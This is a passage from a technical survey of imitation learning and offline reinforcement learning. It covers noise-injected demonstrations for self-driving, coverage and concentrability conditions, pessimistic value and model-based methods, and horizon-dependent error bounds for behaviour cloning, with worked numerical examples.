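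### Shifted cameras and perturbed routes

Developers of self-driving cars often created the disturbed states artificially, as Pomerleau had done for ALVINN. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) mounted three cameras behind the windshield of NVIDIA's test car. The left and right cameras showed what the centre camera would see if the car were shifted to one side. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a history of the project, describes this as a way of augmenting the training data. Software generated other shifts and rotations from the nearest camera's image. Like Pomerleau's program, it assumed flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees, and it labelled each altered image with the steering that would bring the car back on course, here within two seconds.

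With about 72 hours of driving data, the network steered about 98% of the time on a typical local drive, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Bojarski and colleagues did not report a version without shifted images, so the result doesn't show how much the shifted images contributed. *CARLA* (2017), which introduced an open driving simulator, instead disturbed the expert's steering during data collection, as in noise injection.

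Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that about 60 days of expert driving was not enough for behaviour cloning. Their network, built at Waymo, took as input a drawn map of the scene from above instead of camera images, so they could move the car on the map without causing distortion. They shifted the midpoint of a recorded route by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

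Some altered routes went off the road or through other cars. Bansal and colleagues did not want the network to imitate those, so they added losses that penalized collisions and leaving the road. In 20 simulated tests that started with the car out of position, a network trained without altered routes never recovered. A network trained with them recovered in half the tests, and in all of them when the added losses were also given more weight relative to the imitation loss. Only the final version, which ignored the imitation loss on a random half of the examples, usually got past a parked car, while the other versions hit it about half the time.

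The plain cloned network predicted the route in ordinary expert recordings more accurately than this final version, but it drove far worse. Testing on those recordings didn't reveal the worse driving because they had the same gap in coverage as the training set.

### What noise leaves out

Noise only adds states near the expert's path. If the noise moves a car at most 10 centimetres sideways per step and the expert halves any deviation at each step, the deviation never exceeds 20 centimetres, so the recordings never show a car a metre off that path. Disturbing the controls also doesn't produce rare traffic scenes. Bansal and colleagues saw their network become too aggressive in unfamiliar situations, such as when it tried to pass a slow car, and expected that such cases would need exploration in simulation.

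Stronger noise takes the expert to states farther from its usual path, but it also makes the demonstrations more dangerous. On the two-state road, an expert pushed with probability 0.05 loses about 4.7 steps per episode, almost as many as the learner that never returns loses without any pushes. A real car might crash on the first push. Bansal and colleagues avoided this risk by using artificial routes, which no car had to drive.

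More varied states can also make a data set worse. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) showed this in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* with two kinds of noise that lead to the same distribution of states. System noise disturbs the movement after the expert has chosen an action, so the label stays correct, as in DART. Policy noise changes both the action and its label. They tested both kinds on a point moving around an obstacle and on a robot arm fitting a square nut onto a peg.

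System noise generally improved the cloned policy until it spread the states too thinly. Policy noise was only moderately worse than system noise in large data sets but much worse in small ones, because averaging over more similar states removes more of the random error in the labels. If each label has a random error of 0.2, averaging over 400 similar states reduces the error to 0.01, but averaging over four reduces it only to 0.1. Similar states are also rarer in high dimensions. If noise has standard deviation σ in every dimension, the chance that two disturbed states are within σ of each other in every dimension is 52% with one dimension but only 0.15% with ten.

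Belkhale and colleagues then measured human demonstrations of the nut task. The proficient set had 200 demonstrations, and each of the other sets had 100. A lower similarity score means more varied states.

| Demonstrators | Success of cloned policy | State similarity (× 10⁻⁵) | Action variance | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proficient | 58% | 8.2 | 0.073 | 150 |
| better | 36% | 18 | 0.062 | 190 |
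| okay | 12% | 17 | 0.099 | 250 |
| worse | 2% | 12 | 0.061 | 350 |

Neither state variety nor action variance predicted success. The two sets of demonstrations with the most varied states produced the best and the worst policies, and the set that produced the worst had the lowest action variance. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that their measure of action variance missed differences in strategy, such as grasping different parts of the nut. The evidence that consistent actions help therefore comes mainly from the noise experiments.

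### When noise is provably enough

For robots with continuous states and actions, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that one round of noisy demonstrations can be enough, without ever running the learner. This matters because, in the worst case, learning from undisturbed recordings leads to errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. Their theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and an expert whose action depends only on the current state, and it has four further conditions:

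- After a disturbance, the expert returns to its path at an exponential rate.
- The dynamics, the expert's policy and the learned policy are smooth, so their slopes change gradually.
- The noise is no larger than this smoothness allows.
- Half of the recordings contain noise and half do not, and all have the intended actions as labels.

Under these conditions, the learner's deviation from the expert satisfies

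deviation ≤ K · (T/σ²) · (imitation error on the recordings),

where σ is the noise level and K depends on the system but not on T. Both the deviation and the imitation error are sums of squares over an episode, with the deviation capped at 1 per step. A fixed imitation error per step can therefore still lead to a deviation that grows with T², but not exponentially.

The learner's mistakes and the injected noise both enter through the controls, so the noise spreads the data most in the directions where mistakes grow fastest. For example, steering errors move a car sideways but never lift it into the air, so the learner needs no data from airborne cars. Covering only the directions that mistakes can reach is a weaker condition than persistent excitation, which requires variation in every direction.

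The undisturbed recordings are necessary because, in a nonlinear system, disturbances that average to zero can still shift the average path. Zhang and colleagues constructed a problem in which a learner trained only on noisy recordings very probably keeps an error of order σ⁴, however well it fits them. Adding undisturbed recordings removes this error, so the designer can use stronger noise. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces 1/σ² from 100 to 4.

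In their simulations, simple isotropic noise matched DAgger and DART on a running task and was more reliable on the humanoid. At σ = 1, a level they consider sizeable, the noise had a total variance of 0.75 on the running task, compared with 6 for the isotropic noise in Laskey and colleagues' version. This fits the view that the earlier noise failed because it was too large. At σ = 1, using the noisy actions as labels was catastrophic, as the policy-noise experiments would suggest.

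The theorem guarantees that the learner can follow the expert from the same kind of starting states, but it does not cover new tasks. Its smoothness condition excludes experts that switch abruptly between actions, as some planning controllers do. Zhang and colleagues also cautioned that isotropic noise may be undesirable for very dexterous robots, and they did not determine how much further rounds of expert correction would help.

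### Changing the policy instead of the data

Some systems don't need added noise if the policy uses action chunking, which means it predicts several actions from one state and executes them before observing the state again. Zhang and colleagues proved that this prevents compounding error when disturbances die out without feedback, as they do when a low-level controller keeps pulling a robot arm towards its commanded position. The deviation is then at most a constant times the imitation error, whatever the horizon. This result requires long enough chunks and a learned policy that is stable in the dynamics it implicitly predicts.

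Suppose a robot arm's deviation naturally shrinks by 10% per step, but the learner wrongly adds 20% of the deviation it observes. If it observes the arm at every step, the deviation grows by 10% per step, or almost 14,000-fold over 100 steps. Suppose instead that it observes the arm only every tenth step and plans the next ten actions on the wrong assumption that the deviation will halve at each step. Its harmful corrections then also halve at each step within each plan, and the deviation falls to 52% of its initial size after ten steps and 0.15% after 100.

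On a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved success, while predicting more actions without executing them had little effect. On the running task, where disturbances do not die out by themselves, chunking severely hurt performance.

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) changed the loss function instead of the recordings. The method uses a known model of the robot's own dynamics to estimate whether a small deviation from each recorded state would shrink or grow under the learned policy. The loss penalizes growth, so training favours policies that bring the robot back towards the recorded behaviour. In a simulated quadrotor task, Stable-BC needed fewer demonstrations than DART to reach a high success rate. On a real air-hockey table, it beat behaviour cloning when both had up to two minutes of data, but the two scored about the same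 with 20 minutes.

Making a policy stable can conflict with learning the task. When the robot has no model of how the puck moves, Stable-BC also penalizes the policy for reacting to the puck, because any reaction lets an unfamiliar puck position disturb the arm. A policy that ignored the puck would minimize this penalty but never learn to hit the puck, so Mehta and colleagues have to balance the penalty against the ordinary imitation loss.

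## How much coverage offline reinforcement learning needs, 2019 to 2024

Adding noise to demonstrations requires an expert who can still make new ones. An offline learner has only existing recordings, though these usually include a reward for each step. The guarantees for fitted Q-iteration require a concentrability coefficient C that is finite for all policies, and Bellman completeness, which means that the function class contains every regression target. Few real data sets meet the first condition, and the second is hard to check. From 2019, theorists tried to find out which of these conditions a learner could do without.

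### One good leaf in a million

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, started with coverage. They let the learner choose the data distribution μ, because a failure caused by leaving an important state out of the data would show only that the wrong data had been collected.

In their example, each episode starts at the root of a tree, and each action leads to a different branch. After T steps the learner reaches a leaf and gets a reward of 0 or 1. The reward is 1 with probability 1/2 at every leaf except one, where the probability is 1/2 + ε. The learner knows the shape of the tree and only has to find the better leaf.

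With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. Telling a better leaf from an ordinary one takes on the order of 1/ε² samples per leaf, so for ε = 0.1 the learner needs roughly 100 million samples. No choice of μ avoids this, because the rewards at one leaf give the learner no information about any other leaf.

The difficulty in this example comes from C, which is at least about a million for any μ. Every leaf has a policy that reaches it with certainty, but μ can't give all of the leaves more than about a millionth of the data each. The environment therefore rules out good coverage, as it did on the road when the states were full lists of past actions. Realizability and completeness both hold here, and the size of the function class isn't the cause either. The class contains one value function for each possible position of the better leaf, and the guarantees depend on the logarithm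 of that number, which is about 14.

Chen and Jiang then examined completeness. Adding functions to a class never breaks realizability, but it can break completeness, because each new function creates new targets. They also showed that if a class merges certain states and always gives them the same value, completeness holds only if, for every action, the merged states have the same reward and the same probability of leading to each merged group, so it isn't enough for the states to have the same value.

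They proved that a learner with a class of candidate dynamics models doesn't need completeness as a separate assumption. It can calculate every value function and every target that the candidates imply, and so build function classes with the required property. If the true model is among the candidates, the number of samples needed is at most of order

C · ln(number of candidates) / (ε² · (1−γ)⁴),

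where ε is now the acceptable loss as a share of the highest possible value. For learners that have only a class of value functions, Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and a finite C are not enough, but they couldn't prove it.

### Equal values, different futures

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved the conjecture using an example with a single decision. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward of about 3/8 per step. Action 2 leads to one of very many intermediate states, chosen at random, and from there the episode moves to state X, Y or Z and stays there. The reward is 1 per step in X and 0 in Y.

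Action 2 can lead to only some of the intermediate states. Those states lead to X or Y, while the others, which no policy visits, lead to Z or Y. The learner has to decide which of two environments it is in.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that action 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
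| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Better first action | 1 | 2 |

The recordings cover all the intermediate states equally. The share of steps from these states that end in X is 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8 in World 1 and 1/4 · 1/2 = 1/8 in World 2. The share that ends in Z is 3/8 in both, so these totals don't distinguish the worlds. The reward in Z would, but the recordings contain no step that starts in Z. They can omit such steps without making C infinite, because no policy reaches Z. C is at most 16 in both worlds.

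Realizability also holds. Ignoring discounting, every intermediate state has a value of 1/4 per step in World 1 and 1/2 per step in World 2, whether or not action 2 can reach it. A class of two value functions therefore contains the correct one for every policy.

To tell the worlds apart, the learner must find out which intermediate states are reachable, which requires seeing the same state more than once. If a recording shows action 2 leading to state 5,172, that is useful only if another recorded step starts there. When there are far more states than recordings, such repeats almost never happen. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that the number of samples must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and the number of states can be arbitrarily large.

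An interactive learner could solve this by trying action 2 a few hundred times and averaging the rewards. An offline learner would also succeed if the recordings left out the unreachable states, because it could then count how often X follows. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this problem over-coverage. C measures whether data are missing, but not whether irrelevant data are mixed in.

The example does not work if the function class must be complete. When the learner uses World 1's value function to calculate targets under World 2's dynamics, the targets are 1/2 for reachable states and 1/6 for unreachable ones. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of reachable states, so its size would be exponential in the number of states.

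A second construction uses data collected by actual policies, which addresses the objection that nobody collects data in states no policy can visit. It replaces Z with a series of further layers, each half as likely as the one before, so the state with the revealing reward is reachable but almost never appears in the data. The number of samples must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with C or with the horizon 1/(1−γ).

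Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability is enough if μ covers every state that can follow any state and action. This stricter coverage condition is the one-step ratio from the early concentrability papers. It also rules out the first example, because Z can follow a recorded state but has no data of its own.

#### A linear example with two states

Feature coverage, as in the linear models discussed earlier, is a weaker condition than state coverage. When realizability is the only other assumption, feature coverage can be insufficient for learning even with unlimited data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a result of this kind by Amortila, Jiang and Xie that needs only two states. The following small example works similarly.

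Suppose the value of a state is w times a feature φ, with φ = 0.9 in the first state and φ = 1 in the second. The first state always leads to the second with no reward, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and every recorded step starts in the first state. The recordings then imply that the first state is worth 0.9 times as much as the second, or 0.9w = 0.9 · w, which is true for every w. They therefore do not determine the value of either state, even though the feature ratio is only 1/0.81, or about 1.2.

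### Merged states and whole trajectories

The guarantees above treat the data as separate steps, but most real recordings are whole episodes. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) asked whether having whole episodes makes learning easier. They studied policy evaluation, where the learner only has to estimate the value of a given policy.

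When almost every state appears at most once in the data, a learner can distinguish two states only if some candidate value function gives them different values. It therefore has to merge the states that all candidates value equally and estimate how the policy moves between the merged groups. These estimates depend on how common each state is in the data. Jia and colleagues compared how often the policy visits each group in this merged model with how often the group appears in the data, and called the largest ratio the aggregated concentrability coefficient. They proved that the number of samples needed in the worst case grows with this coefficient, and that a version of Xie and Jiang's algorithm succeeds with a number of samples polynomial in it.

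Their example of how large it can get has three states at each step, called A, B and E here. Half of the episodes start in E, and nearly all the others start in A. The policy to be evaluated moves from A to B and from B to E, then stays in E. The policy that made the recordings almost always takes a different action, which leaves the state unchanged half the time and otherwise leads to E. The candidate value functions give A and B the same value, so the learner merges the two states.

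A is much more common than B in the recordings, and it leads to B, which is in the same group. In the merged world, the evaluated policy therefore usually stays in the group at each step, though in reality it always leaves within two steps. The recordings contain about half as much data on the group at each step as at the one before, so the policy appears, in the merged world, to spend much of its time where there is almost no data. The ratios in the example are as follows.

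| Horizon T | Largest ratio, real states | Largest ratio, merged states |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 14,000 | about 20 million |
| 40 | about 120,000 | about 7 × 10¹³ |

The first ratio grows roughly as T³, and the second grows exponentially. Merging can also have the opposite effect. If the learner merges all the states at each step into one group, the ratio is 1.

Whole trajectories record what happens after two particular actions in a row, which separate steps do not. In the first version of the hard problem, this information would have been enough to find the answer. Jia and colleagues removed the advantage by inserting extra steps between the original ones. At each extra step, one action keeps the current state, and the other replaces it with a random state drawn from μ. The recording policy chooses between them with equal probability. After ten extra steps, the chance that it has never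 replaced the state is 1 in 1,024, so a recorded episode is almost always a string of unrelated steps. The evaluated policy always keeps its state, so its value does not change, and the largest ratio for the real states at most doubles.

In the worst case, whole trajectories are no better than separate steps for evaluating a policy. Jia and colleagues leave open whether the same is true for finding a good policy. They also ask which further assumptions would let a learner benefit from trajectories, since real tasks may not resemble a problem designed to make trajectories useless.

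### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The work above concerns what the learner can represent, while other work reduced the coverage requirement itself. Fitted Q-iteration needs data that cover every policy, but a learner that avoids choices its data don't support needs coverage only of the policy it is supposed to match.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this weaker condition, single-policy coverage. The coefficient C* is the largest ratio d^π/μ for one target policy, usually an optimal one. In the two-state road example, with 5% of the recorded steps off the road, C is 40 but C* for the expert is about 1.1.

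For example, suppose a task has one step and no state, and 1,000 records cover 92 options. The best option always gives a reward of 0.5 and appears 909 times, so C* = 1.1. The other 91 options appear once each and give a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. About 23 of them will have a recorded reward of 1. A learner that picks the option with the highest average recorded reward will choose one of these and get 0.25 on average instead of 0.5.

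Pessimism means subtracting a penalty from each estimate that shrinks as the number of records grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues use

b(a) = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2N(a) ),

where N(a) is the number of records for option a, K is the number of options, and δ is the accepted probability that some estimate is off by more than its penalty. With δ = 0.001, the penalty is 0.08 for the best option and 2.46 for each of the others. The penalized estimates are 0.42 and at most −1.46, so the learner chooses the best option.

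The penalized estimate is, with high probability, a lower bound on the true reward. Write r for true rewards, L for penalized estimates, â for the chosen option and a* for the best one. Then

r(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*).

The first inequality holds because L is a lower bound, the second because the learner picked the option with the highest L, and the third because the estimate for a* is within b(a*) of the truth. The final bound doesn't include the penalty for the chosen option, so it depends only on how much data there is on the best option. In this example, it limits the loss to 0.16. The same argument works if a* is any other option with enough data, so the learner does nearly as well as every option that the recordings cover.

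For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract the penalty in every round of value iteration:

Q(s, a) ← estimated reward − b(s, a) + γ · (estimated value of the next state).

A poorly recorded action lowers the value of the states that lead to it, so the learner also avoids paths that pass through unfamiliar territory later on. With S states and N records, and apart from constants and logarithms, the expected loss is at most

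√( S · C* / ((1−γ)⁵ · N) ).

This guarantee applies to problems with few enough states to count each one. It doesn't contradict the lower bound on the number of samples in the two-worlds example, since that bound also grows with the number of states.

A pessimistic learner can miss the best policy when that policy isn't in the data. Suppose the one-step task had one more option, which always gives a reward of 0.9 but never appears in the data. The learner would still choose the option that gives 0.5. C* would be infinite for the new option, so the guarantee would apply only to the recorded ones.

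### As the recordings approach expert data

C* is 1 when the data distribution equals the target policy's occupancy, as in recordings of an expert who acts optimally. Rashidinejad and colleagues found that the loss then shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N, where N is the number of records. Halving the loss therefore takes twice as many records instead of four times as many.

The transition between the two rates is clearest in tasks where each episode has one step but the situation varies, such as choosing a treatment for each new patient. If there are at least two situations, the loss of the pessimistic learner is of order

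√( S · (C* − 1) / N ) + S/N,

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. With S = 100 and constants ignored, the formula gives the following losses.

| C* | One million records | Four million records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000025 |
| 1.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The S/N term comes from situations where the records contain no example of the right action. The other term comes from situations where wrong actions are common enough to be confused with the right one. These situations can make up only about a C* − 1 share of the task, because the records would otherwise contain too few right actions. Everywhere else, the right action has far more records than the wrong ones, so its penalty is much smaller and the learner picks it even if the estimated rewards are noisy.

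For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved the 1/N rate only when C* is within about 1/N of 1, which allows almost no imperfect actions in the data. Their upper and lower bounds do not match when C* is above that range but not clearly above 1. They conjecture that the pessimistic algorithm is optimal in this gap as well.

These results describe how the loss scales, but they can't be used to decide how much data to collect. For example, the penalty in the many-step algorithm contains a factor of 2,000 under the square root. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a million records, the algorithm splits the data into 139 parts of about 7,200 records each, and the penalty for every action exceeds the highest possible total reward. The algorithm starts with the most common recorded action in each state and changes it only when the penalized value improves. That never happens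 here, so it would return its initial policy, the same one behaviour cloning would produce.

### Pessimistic dynamics models

Ross and Bagnell's bound for planning in a model fitted once requires the data to cover whatever policy the planner chooses. Pessimism removes this requirement. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) keep every candidate model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

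The reasoning has the same three steps as before. Let W(π) be the highest total cost of policy π in any of the remaining models. If the true model is among them, then for any comparison policy π′

J(π̂) ≤ W(π̂) ≤ W(π′) ≤ J(π′) + (largest error of the remaining models about π′).

The last term depends only on π′, so the data need to cover only π′. Uehara and Sun measure this coverage by comparing the models' squared errors under π′ with those on the data, much as the coefficient for linear models does. This measure can therefore be finite even if π′ visits states missing from the data, provided that every candidate model that is accurate on the data is also accurate in those states.

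In the earlier bridge example, the bridge had a cost of 5.01 under the fitted model, slightly below the main road's 5.10. A model in which the turn-off always leads to the queue fits the single record of the turn-off at least as well, so the bridge's worst-case cost is 9.51. The pessimistic planner therefore stays on the main road and loses nothing.

Searching through all plausible neural networks is impractical, so working systems use simpler signs of uncertainty. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, each train several networks on the same recordings. In MOPO, each network predicts the next state and a standard deviation, and the method subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the largest standard deviation. In the bridge example, any penalty above 0.09 at the turn-off would make the planner choose the main road. In MOReL, if the networks' predictions differ by more than a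 threshold, the planner's model instead sends the episode to a halting state with a very low reward, so the planner learns to avoid actions that lead there.

Both signals can fail to detect missing data. Networks trained on expert recordings from the two-state road may all predict "on the road" after a turn, because every recorded step ended on the road. If they all predict this confidently, neither method penalizes turning, even though the prediction is wrong.

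Experiments by 2020 had also shown that the best approach depended on the data. According to Rashidinejad and colleagues, pessimistic dynamics models did better on randomly collected data, while methods that keep the new policy close to the one that collected the data did better on nearly expert data.

#### A few expert demonstrations and many poor ones

MILO, a 2021 method by Chang, Uehara and colleagues, uses a pessimistic model to imitate an expert without needing rewards. It starts with a small set of expert demonstrations and a large set of recordings from a worse policy. It fits dynamics models to the large set, then trains a policy inside them to visit the same states and take the same actions as the expert, with a penalty where the models are uncertain.

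On the two-state road, the large set might come from a careless driver who sometimes goes into the field and turns back. Nobody has labelled these turns as correct, and the driver may drive badly overall. But the recordings show that turning in the field leads back to the road, and the expert demonstrations show that the car should be on the road. Together they contain enough information to learn the recovery. In DAgger, the expert provides the same information by labelling the field state with the correct action.

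The theory behind MILO requires the large data set to cover the expert's states and actions, but not everything else. In simulated control tasks in MuJoCo, the policies that produced the large set scored less than half as much as the expert. MILO still imitated the expert using this set and very few expert state-action pairs, while behaviour cloning on the expert pairs alone failed. This is a fair test of whether poor recordings can be useful, but it does not show how MILO compares with cloning from a large set of expert demonstrations.

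### When rewards are better than imitation

If every recorded action is good, cloning and pessimistic reinforcement learning have similar guarantees. Their guarantees differ when some of the recorded actions are bad, even if most are good. In a task with one-step episodes and a C* of 1.1, up to about a tenth of the situations can have a wrong action that is as common in the records as the right one, or slightly more common. A learner that copies the most common action gets those situations wrong however many records it has. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that its loss can stay at C* − 1, which is 0.1 here, while the pessimistic learner's loss goes to zero because it also uses the rewards.

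With only one situation and C* below 2, copying the most common action works better than pessimistic learning. The right action is then expected to make up more than half of the records, and the chance that it isn't the most common one falls exponentially with the number of records, N. The pessimistic learner's error bound shrinks only as 1/√N. A high enough penalty would make this learner copy the most common action too, but it would then do badly on data with a larger C*, and an offline learner usually doesn't know C* in advance.

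Kumar, Hong and colleagues compared the two approaches on longer tasks in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022). Their analysis suggests that offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning even with expert data if only a few states in each episode require a particular action. In a building with wide corridors and narrow doors, for instance, almost any steering works in the corridors. Offline reinforcement learning can learn from the rewards that precision matters at the doors, while cloning treats deviations in both places as equally serious.

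They also found that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data can outperform cloning on expert data, especially when the horizon is long. Their experiments included mazes, simulated robot manipulation and Atari games. Noisy data are useful here for a different reason than in DART. A recorded mistake is not labelled with the correct action, and behaviour cloning would copy it, but offline reinforcement learning can use the reward and next state to learn how bad the mistake was and how an episode can continue after it.

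### What expert recordings leave undetermined

Expert-only data are a special case for pessimism, since C* for the expert is 1 while C is usually infinite. Three versions of the two-state road would give identical recordings, because the expert goes straight in all of them. In the first, turning in the field brings the car back to the road. In the second, the field is a swamp and no action gets the car out. In the third, the field is a faster road where every step earns a bonus.

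A pessimistic learner also goes straight in all three versions, because the data contain thousands of records of that action and none of turning, so it does exactly as well as the expert. In the third version this is far from optimal, but that can't be determined from these recordings. An offline learner may be able to match the best policy in its data, and here the data contain only the expert's.

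The learner's dynamics model can be wrong about every state-action pair that the expert never visits without affecting the policy's score. The guarantee covers only that score, measured from the usual starting states, so it can hold whatever the model predicts will happen after a turn.

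## When behaviour cloning suffices, 2020 to 2026

Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, T²ε, takes the learner's error rate ε as given. It doesn't show how large the loss will be after training on N recorded episodes, or whether another method could do better with the same recordings. Theorists have worked on both questions since 2020 and found that, depending on the assumptions, the quadratic growth can disappear or the error can grow exponentially.

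### Counting the states nobody recorded

Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a finite number of states in which the expert may follow a different rule at every time step. Behaviour cloning copies the expert wherever a demonstration shows what to do and picks an arbitrary action everywhere else.

Suppose the expert is in a given state with probability p at a given step. The chance that all N recordings miss this state and a new episode then reaches it is p(1 − p)^N, which is at most about 0.37/N. This chance is small because common states are almost always in the recordings and very rare ones hardly ever come up in new episodes. Summing it over all S states gives an error rate of order S/N, and substituting this into the quadratic bound gives an expected loss of order ST²/N.

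Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on this order in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during N episodes of its own. For example, a driving task might present a random state at each step, where one action is safe and every other action puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the episode. The expert can label each state as the learner drives, but the learner still sees only T states per episode, as many as in a recorded demonstration, and labels collected in the ditch are useless.

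The expert's help is valuable if mistakes are recoverable, meaning that one wrong action loses at most u in total reward if the expert acts from then on. Liu and colleagues give DAgger's bound in this case as order uST/N, and credit a 2021 paper by Rajaraman and others with proving its advantage over cloning. With S = 100, T = 100, u = 1 and constants ignored, DAgger needs 10,000 episodes to reduce its bound to one lost step, while cloning needs a million.

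A learner that knows the dynamics can also do better than cloning without querying the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert in recorded states and elsewhere chooses actions that make its distribution of states resemble the expert's. Its loss is at most of order ST^1.5/N, which for T = 100 is a tenth of the bound for cloning.

### Why cloning did so well on benchmarks

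Spencer and colleagues wanted to explain why practitioners often found that cloning worked. They assumed unlimited expert demonstrations, so the only properties of a task that mattered were whether the policy class contains the expert's policy (realizability) and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach.

In the easy regime, realizability holds, meaning that some candidate policy matches the expert. With enough data, ε falls to zero, and so does T²ε. In the hard regime, no candidate policy matches the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Error that grows with T² is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert can correct the learner.

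They call the middle case the Goldilocks regime. No candidate matches the expert, but the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Cloning's extra cost is then at most the smaller of

T · C · u · ε and T²ε.

For T = 100, ε = 0.001, C = 5 and u = 1, these are 0.5 and 10. The finite ratio helps because ε now includes errors in some of the states where recovery happens. If the expert spends 1% of its steps off the road, a learner with an overall error rate of 0.1% can be wrong on at most 10% of those steps.

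Spencer and colleagues also proposed ALICE, a method that can remove C from the bound using a simulator and no further help from the expert. One version runs the learner in the simulator, estimates which states the learner visits too often, and gives the expert's recordings of those states more weight in training. This can't work for a state the expert never visited, because there is no recording to reweight.

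Spencer and colleagues then tested plain cloning on seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert episodes for each. Cloning matched the expert's score of 500 on CartPole and scored 5,349 on Walker2d, against the expert's 5,496. The largest gap was on Ant, where cloning scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, and both scores varied widely. Earlier papers had reported poor results for cloning, but it did reasonably well when Spencer and colleagues repeated the experiments with better optimization and other model classes.

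The experts in these benchmarks were trained policies, which makes realizability easy to satisfy. The results therefore don't show that cloning would work when the expert is a human driver who sees more than the camera records. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks are in the Goldilocks regime, but they did not measure how many are.

### Counting wrong episodes instead of wrong steps

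Foster and colleagues extended the easy case to a finite number of recordings. They assume the expert's policy is one of M candidates and the learner picks the candidate with the lowest log loss. The argument below applies to an expert that always takes the same action in a given state.

1. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, the expert's and the learner's episodes are identical until they first disagree. The chance p that an episode contains a disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, and expert episodes are enough to measure it.
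2. An episode without a disagreement loses nothing. If the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and R, an episode with a disagreement loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most R · p.
3. The learner repeats all the expert's actions in an episode with probability e^(−L), where L is its log loss added up over the steps. The chance of a disagreement is 1 − e^(−L), which is at most L.
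4. Because one candidate is the expert, choosing the lowest log loss makes p of order ln(M)/N. The length of the episodes does not enter.

The full proof uses the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's episodes in place of L. This is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible episodes, where P and Q are their probabilities under the two policies. It lies between 0 and 2, whereas a log loss can be infinite. The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

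expected loss ≤ 8R · ln(2M/δ) / N.

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, the learner loses at most about 1% of R.

#### What the reward range changes

In a game with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, R is 1. The learner in this example wins at most one percentage point less often than the expert, whether a game lasts 100 moves or 10,000. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, as in most earlier theory, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. In both cases, the quadratic bound loses one factor of T.

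The older theorem is still correct, but it uses only the average error per step. Suppose p is 1%, T is 100 and R is 100, so the loss is at most 1. If each bad episode contains one disagreement, ε is 0.0001 and T²ε is also 1. If the learner disagrees at every step of a bad episode, ε is 0.01 and T²ε is 100, although the loss is still at most 1. The quadratic bound is larger in the second case because it must also hold when the same number of errors is spread over many episodes.

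Realizability lets the log loss of a whole episode keep falling as recordings are added. If a network's log loss instead levels off at 0.001 per step, its loss per episode is 0.1 for 100 steps and 1 for 1,000. With up to 1 unit of reward per step, the bound R · L is then 0.001 · T², which again grows quadratically with the episode length T.

#### One rule or a separate rule for every step

The new bound is compatible with Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case because the two results cover different sets of policies. With A actions, there are A^S policies that use the same rule at every step, so ln M is S · ln A. If policies may use a different rule at each step, ln M is T times as large, and the bound is again quadratic in T when R = T.

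Most neural policies use the same weights at every step. For such policies, Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every learner loses at least on the order of T/N, even if it can query the expert and u = 1. DAgger therefore does not, in general, improve on behaviour cloning's dependence on the horizon when weights are shared across steps. It can improve on it when the policy has a separate rule for each step, because DAgger's bound then has u where cloning's has R.

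An expert that acts at random is harder to imitate because the learner has to estimate probabilities. Estimating the bias of a coin from N tosses leaves an error of about 1/√N, and the worst-case loss from N recordings is similarly of order R · √(ln(M)/N). When R = T, the number of recordings needed to keep the loss below a fixed fraction of R, such as 10%, doesn't grow with T, but the number needed to keep it below a fixed amount of reward grows as T².

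Interaction can help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues give an example with two-step episodes in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule. An offline learner needs many recordings to imitate that rule. DAgger can get the first action wrong and quickly learn how to correct it at the second step.

#### Testing the horizon

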